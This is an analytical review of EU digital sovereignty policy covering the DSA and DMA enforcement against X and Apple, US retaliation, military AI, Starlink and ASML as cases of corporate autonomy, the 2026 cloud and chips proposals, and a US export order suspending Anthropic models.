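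The new powers and the new ban can both apply to X's chatbot Grok. In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into X after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. The ban covers systems designed to make such images and systems that predictably produce them because their providers failed to take reasonable precautions. For AI inside a large platform, the authorities are to start with the risk assessments that the DSA requires, and the AI Office can also investigate breaches of the AI Act.

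### X and Apple

The Commission imposed its first DSA fine, of €120 million, on X on 5 December 2025. It found three breaches. X sold its blue "verified" badge without meaningfully checking who the buyers were, which could deceive users. X also left required information out of its public archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these findings concerned opinions that X had allowed or removed, though a separate investigation covered illegal content and disinformation. X challenged the decision at the General Court in February 2026.

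In the DMA case, the Commission fined Apple €500 million on 23 April 2025 for preventing app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store. Apple's 2024 competition fine for similar conduct came five years after Spotify's complaint. The DMA bans the conduct outright for gatekeepers, so the Commission did not have to prove dominance or harm, and it imposed the fine 13 months after opening proceedings. Apple revised its terms in June 2025 and appealed.

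### The American case and the Commission's reply

The American government treats such decisions as trade barriers. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. After the Commission fined Apple and Meta under the DMA, the White House called the fines a new form of economic extortion. In August Trump threatened further tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. He also complained that such rules spared Chinese companies.

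The subject also came up in the trade talks. In a joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU and the US committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the Commission insisted that it had not put its digital laws up for negotiation. In November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in those laws. In December, after the fine on X, the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Spotify, SAP and Mistral among possible targets.

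The US government objects to the DSA mainly over speech. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine on X an attack on the American people. On 23 December 2025 his department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor American opinions. One was Thierry Breton, who had helped create the DSA as a European commissioner. The other four worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

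The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its market, that its rules apply to all companies regardless of origin, and that the X decision had nothing to do with censorship. The record partly supports this reply. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has been a gatekeeper under the DMA since 2023, and the Commission has opened DSA proceedings against the Chinese marketplaces AliExpress and Temu. American companies can also benefit, since the DMA helps app developers such as Epic Games against Apple and Google.

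The American case is stronger on the DMA's design. Its thresholds for turnover, market value and users mostly catch American companies, and European politicians discussed this openly. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, who led the Parliament's work on the law, told the *Financial Times* that it should concentrate on the five largest American companies and perhaps Alibaba. He opposed adding a European gatekeeper just to please President Biden. Size explains much of the focus on American companies, as it does in the competition cases, but remarks like Schwab's make it harder to show that nationality played no part.

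### Influence over companies and over governments

Broeders and colleagues expected the EU to have more geopolitical weight in hybrid laws than in foreign policy. These cases support that expectation where companies are concerned. The Commission could act alone, which it could not do against Huawei. Apple changed its terms, and most leading American AI developers signed the code of practice.

The cases support the claim less well where foreign governments are concerned. Market law lets the EU act as one until another state retaliates. At that point, differences between its members matter again, because neither the DSA nor the DMA gives the Commission a way to respond to tariffs or visa bans. The EU has an anti-coercion law, in force since December 2023, which allows it to restrict trade and investment in response to economic pressure. But a qualified majority of governments must first agree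 that coercion has taken place, and in 2025 they disagreed about whether even to threaten to use the law against the United States.

Apple's fine was far below the DMA's limit of 10% of worldwide turnover. This might suggest caution towards Washington, but it might equally reflect that the law was new and the breach was short.

The article also claims that geopolitical posture invites charges of protectionism. The EU does face such charges, but the article may overstate the role of posture. In February 2015, before the EU adopted the language of digital sovereignty, President Obama said that European complaints about Google and Facebook sometimes served commercial interests. Costs to American companies would probably have led to the same charge whatever words European politicians used.

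An official's posture can still make a charge against the EU more persuasive. In August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on X, Breton published a letter reminding Musk of the platform's duties under the DSA. The Commission said it had not coordinated the letter's timing or wording with Breton, but American officials later cited the letter when they barred him from the United States. Broeders and his co-authors largely missed this kind of risk. They expected damage mostly to the EU's reputation for free trade, but the dispute over the DSA concerns freedom of expression, one of the rights on which the EU bases its normative power.

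### Military AI and the power of companies

*Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) approaches AI and geopolitics through war instead of regulation. It collects short essays that grew out of a seminar in The Hague in May 2024. Broeders co-wrote only the introduction, with Raluca Csernatoni and Lise Andersen.

The three argue that investors' hype, rivalry between states and popular myths make military AI seem inevitable, and that this belief helps bring it about. The same stories make violence seem distant and routine. Governments that think they need superiority in AI may also "cede critical infrastructural power" to companies whose ambitions are not always transparent or accountable.

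Other contributors develop parts of this argument. Marijn Hoijtink describes how armies and companies treat Ukraine as a laboratory, which blurs the line between developing a weapon and using it. Her examples include Schmidt, the AI Act critic, whose company White Stork has tested AI-guided drones there. Ingvild Bode argues that keeping a person "in the loop" doesn't guarantee meaningful control, because the software changes how that person decides.

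These essays identify how people justify military AI better than they measure how much those justifications matter. Armies may also buy such systems because they work or because an enemy already has them, and the introduction includes no test for separating these motives from the influence of myths.

The argument has an implication for the AI Act, though Broeders does not draw this inference in the introduction. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission can therefore supervise a company's general-purpose model on the European market, but the Act does not let it supervise a system that the company builds solely for an army. If military contracts are an important source of corporate power, that source is largely outside the scope of the EU's main AI law.

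In an essay of her own, Csernatoni proposes the term "AI Empire" for the joint power of technology companies and states. She argues that traditional arms manufacturers mainly served national strategies, whereas large technology companies have geopolitical influence of their own because they control data, computing power and infrastructure. She leaves open whether American companies extend the power of the United States or hold separate power. The disputes over European rules offer evidence for both views. The US government threatened tariffs on its companies' behalf, but most of the leading American developers signed the AI code of practice even though the US mission to the EU had objected to the draft only months earlier.

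## Cloud, chips and the power of technology companies

Rules can make a foreign company change its terms, but they do not give Europe its own cloud provider or chip factory. The 2023 article covers two early attempts to supply these, Gaia-X and the Chips Act.

### Gaia-X and the first Chips Act

Twenty-two German and French companies and organisations founded Gaia-X after their governments concluded that the car, healthcare and finance industries were sending too much valuable data to American clouds. The founders planned common standards rather than a single European rival to Amazon. The standards would let customers share data across many European providers, so that those providers could grow and compete. American companies could join if they accepted the rules, which included European data protection law.

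By the time Broeders and colleagues wrote about Gaia-X, it was in serious trouble. Its members were fighting among themselves, and Microsoft and other American providers, which had the most to lose from easy switching, were helping to decide how users would move their data between providers. Broeders and colleagues suspected that the project might be undermining the autonomy it was supposed to strengthen.

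They list Gaia-X among the EU's internal market policies, which is odd because Gaia-X is an association and no EU law obliges anyone to follow its standards. Its troubles show what can happen to a sovereignty project when nobody has the authority to settle its disputes, but they reveal little about the EU's market powers.

The Chips Act was a more conventional EU measure. Von der Leyen presented the plan in 2021 as a matter of "tech sovereignty" as well as competitiveness. Broeders and his co-authors warned that the EU could not become self-sufficient in semiconductors, would need partners such as the United States, and should avoid a subsidy race with them. The law took effect in September 2023 and aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors judged that the EU was very unlikely to reach that goal, and the Commission's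 own forecast was 11.7%.

### Companies as more than instruments

In *Digital corporate autonomy* (2025), Dennis Broeders, Arun Sukumar, Monica Kello and Lise Andersen turn from governments to the companies that governments depend on. They object to theories of geoeconomics (the use of economic means for geopolitical ends) that treat companies as instruments of states.

They mainly criticise "weaponised interdependence", a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Money, data and goods travel through networks with a few central points, and a state with authority over such a point can spy on what passes through it or cut off a rival. This works only if the company that runs the point cooperates. In 2021 Farrell and Newman conceded that they had treated businesses as "passive transmitters of state policy".

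Digital corporate autonomy is the power of large technology companies to choose whether to comply with, resist or act ahead of states. The four authors call it a characteristic of these companies, not a strategy, so a company can have it even when it obeys a state. They compare it with the EU's strategic autonomy, and neither term means self-sufficiency.

The concept rests on infrastructural power and the growing use of informal arrangements between states. Infrastructural power is the leverage of whoever runs networks, clouds or supply-chain links that others cannot replace. The informal arrangements have no treaty or permanent secretariat. Governments like them because they are flexible and less likely to conflict openly with World Trade Organization commitments. They also let companies take part and give them more room to bargain over what the arrangements require.

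This definition makes the theory hard to test. If a company can show autonomy by either obeying or defying a government, no single decision counts against the theory. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a company and a government wanted different things.

### Ukraine's data and Starlink

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian government ran its digital services from servers in major government buildings in Kyiv, where a missile strike could have paralysed them. That month Ukraine changed its law to let government data and some private data leave the country. Microsoft moved the data of all government bodies, including the military, schools and hospitals, to data centres across Europe. It provided this service, worth $540 million, for free. Amazon supplied portable storage devices, which the government used to take millions more gigabytes abroad.

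Broeders and colleagues conclude that Ukraine gave up some of its digital sovereignty for resilience. In the terms of the 2023 article, Ukraine kept its authority over the data but gave American companies much of the control, because they hold the data abroad under foreign law. This was sensible because control over a server is of little use if an enemy can destroy it. But the arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill, and countries that host the servers, such as Poland, have become potential targets.

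Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, showed how goodwill can run out. Ukraine's forces relied on its 42,000 terminals for communication on the battlefield, and no government could replace them. The company restricted the service at least three times:

- In September and October 2022, troops trying to retake occupied territory found that Starlink did not work beyond the front line.
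- Around the same time, Musk refused to switch it on along the coast of Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet with naval drones. He thought the attack would escalate the war.
- In February 2023 the company limited the use of Starlink for offensive purposes, particularly drone strikes.

SpaceX also pressed the US government into agreeing to pay $145 million for the Ukrainian military's use of the service. After the story leaked, Musk appeared to withdraw the request, and several government agencies later agreed to share the cost.

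Starlink is much better evidence for the theory than Microsoft or Amazon. As far as anyone knows, the US government did not ask Microsoft or Amazon to help Ukraine, but it supported Ukraine too, so their conduct also fits the theories that the article attacks. Musk went against the wishes of the government that depended on him and alarmed the Pentagon. But the article acknowledges that SpaceX's ownership makes the service unusually dependent on one man's opinions, which makes it risky to generalise to companies with ordinary shareholders and boards.

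### ASML and the secret export deal

The second case concerns a European company, ASML of the Netherlands, which is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML is also one of the few makers of the older deep ultraviolet machines. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding to restrict exports of such technology to China. They kept it secret, and the Dutch and Japanese export rules that followed do not mention it.

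ASML promised to comply with the Dutch rules, but only to the letter, giving up sales of its most sensitive machines and no others. Chinese customers hurried to buy less advanced machines before the licensing rules took effect. When the Americans wanted these sales to stop early, Dutch officials advised them to approach ASML directly. The company also had influence at home. In 2024 the government set aside €2.5 billion for infrastructure and education around Eindhoven, partly to keep ASML from moving major operations abroad.

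ASML has also used its position to help the Dutch and American governments. In 2019 it bought Mapper, a struggling Dutch company whose technology it did not need, because both governments feared that Mapper would come under Chinese control.

The article describes ASML's conduct as reluctant compliance and does not overstate what the company achieved. ASML gained time and a narrow reading of the deal. But the United States also restricts exports of advanced chipmaking equipment that contains American components, and it tightened its rules after the deal. ASML could bargain over an informal understanding much more easily than over American law.

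The case is also awkward for European strategic autonomy. ASML gives Europe leverage over the world's chip industry that few countries can match, yet the US government started the restrictions and the Dutch government negotiated them. It turned to the rest of the EU mainly for support, so that other European suppliers would not take the Chinese orders that ASML had to refuse.

### The package of June 2026

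On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and Chips Act 2.0. According to Commission figures cited by Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to around 15% in 2022. The Commission insists that technological sovereignty does not mean protectionism or decoupling.

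The cloud law would sort services into four "Union assurance levels". Providers could declare for themselves that they meet level 1, but would need an independent audit for the others.

| Level | Main requirements | Can a provider under foreign control qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU | Yes, if its home country does not oblige it to report unexploited security flaws to the authorities |
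| 2 | All staff and equipment that run the service in the EU; EU cloud security certificate; checks on foreign software | Yes, if it can keep the service running, block foreign access to customer data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls |
| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU | Only if the Commission has recognised its home country |
| 4 | As level 3, with a stricter security certificate and effective control over all software | No |

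To be recognised for level 3, a country would need an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately. It would also have to keep its market open to European cloud providers and have no power to make its own providers degrade or disrupt their services. Level 4 could also exclude some European companies, such as Bleu, which belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini but runs Microsoft's software.

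Almost any company that sells cloud services to the public sector would have to reach level 1. Governments would then assess the risks of the services that support critical public functions, in fields such as energy, health, border control and defence, and require at least level 2 for each. A public body that had to change provider as a result would have twelve months to do so. It could depart from the rules if no recognised provider offered the service or if the cost was disproportionate. Private operators of essential services could make similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later require some of them to do so.

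Other parts of the law are meant to increase supply. Member states would designate zones where data centres get their permits within twelve months. In tenders, public bodies would also give points to bidders that develop technology or use hardware made in the EU, though probably no more than 15 out of 120.

Chips Act 2.0 aims to strengthen the semiconductor industry, reduce dependencies and improve preparation for supply crises. The first Chips Act concentrated on production and research. According to a note from the Dutch government, the new proposal adds measures to create demand, for instance by encouraging large AI computing centres and public buyers to use chips developed in Europe. This is a reasonable correction, because a subsidised factory still needs customers, but it doesn't make self-sufficiency more realistic.

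### What governments want from it

The Dutch government's *Fiche* (2026) on the cloud law, an assessment sent to parliament on 26 June, supports most of the proposal. The Dutch had argued for graded levels and welcomed them. But they doubt that every critical public function needs level 2, and they want the Commission to explain why the most critical sectors, including defence, need level 4. They also question whether the Commission should be able to overrule a government's choice of level, and object that the treaty articles on which the proposal is based do not cover planning rules for data centres.

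The dispute over the Commission's power bears on the risk of strategic cacophony raised in the 2023 article. Covington's lawyers expect that governments could assign quite different levels to similar activities. Letting the Commission overrule them would limit these differences, but it would also move a judgement about national security to Brussels, which governments resisted over 5G suppliers.

EU governments have disagreed about foreign clouds before. France wanted the highest level of the EU's cloud security certificate to exclude providers subject to foreign law. The Netherlands and several other countries objected, and drafters removed the requirement in 2024. According to the Dutch assessment, most governments are likely to support the new law's goals, but some will probably defend cooperation with non-European providers while others press for European ones.

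In February 2026 Reuters reported that the United States had ordered its diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives. The Dutch government told parliament in response that the EU must not change its rules under pressure from other countries. In its assessment of the cloud law, the government nevertheless warned of possible retaliation and noted that foreign governments and companies had already called the package too protectionist.

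The law needs the Parliament's approval and a qualified majority of governments, and was still in the legislative process on 18 November. On that date, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) noted that several European groups supported the law and that others, mostly from outside the EU, complained of discrimination.

### The order to Anthropic

Nine days after the Commission presented the package, a US order showed Europe's dependence on American technology in practice. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the AI developer Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order cited national security and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models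 for everyone.

European users therefore lost access, as did Americans, though Anthropic's less powerful models remained available. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). The interruption lasted almost three weeks.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Two former British ministers pointed out that researchers, companies and hospitals had been using the model, according to the French AI news site ActuIA. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such measures should not discriminate against partners and that Europe should strengthen its technological sovereignty, MEXC reported.

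The episode shows a limit to digital corporate autonomy. Anthropic's customers could not easily replace its product, yet the company complied the same evening with an order that, it said, gave no details of the security concern. This fits the 2025 article's discussion of informality. ASML was a foreign company bargaining over an unpublished understanding, whereas Anthropic faced a formal order from its own government.

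### Dependence on companies and on their governments

The assurance levels mainly concern whether a foreign government could read a customer's data, learn of security flaws before anyone else or interrupt a service. After June 2026, the Commission would find it hard to conclude that the United States lacks the power to disrupt services, so American providers would probably struggle to reach level 3. Even level 2 would be difficult, because they cannot easily escape American trade controls.

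But the levels apply to cloud services, and the June order concerned AI models. Running Fable 5 in a European data centre would not have helped, because the order depended on the user's nationality. In its *Fiche* (2026) on the whole package, the Dutch government complains that the package contains no concrete measures for developing AI models and software. The government plans to go further in its own offices and allow only "sovereign" generative AI.

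The package does less about the power of companies themselves. Starlink's owner, not the American government, refused to switch the service on near Crimea, and a European owner with the same infrastructural power could make a similar decision. An ownership rule changes which government can give a provider orders, but it doesn't give customers an alternative.

The measures on open-source software, which anyone may use and adapt, are more relevant here. Public bodies would have to encourage its use and share software developed for them. The Dutch government supports this partly because it would keep customers from replacing dependence on a foreign supplier with dependence on a European one. The proposed EuroCloud Federation would also reduce public bodies' need for private providers by letting them share their own computing capacity.

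Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, doubt that this will be enough. They argue that the law presents dependence as a question of sovereignty but treats it as an information-security risk, and that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up open and interoperable European technology. The small credit for European technology in public tenders and the law's focus on critical public functions both support their view. For the Dutch government, that narrow focus is an advantage because it leaves most of the cloud market open to foreign providers.
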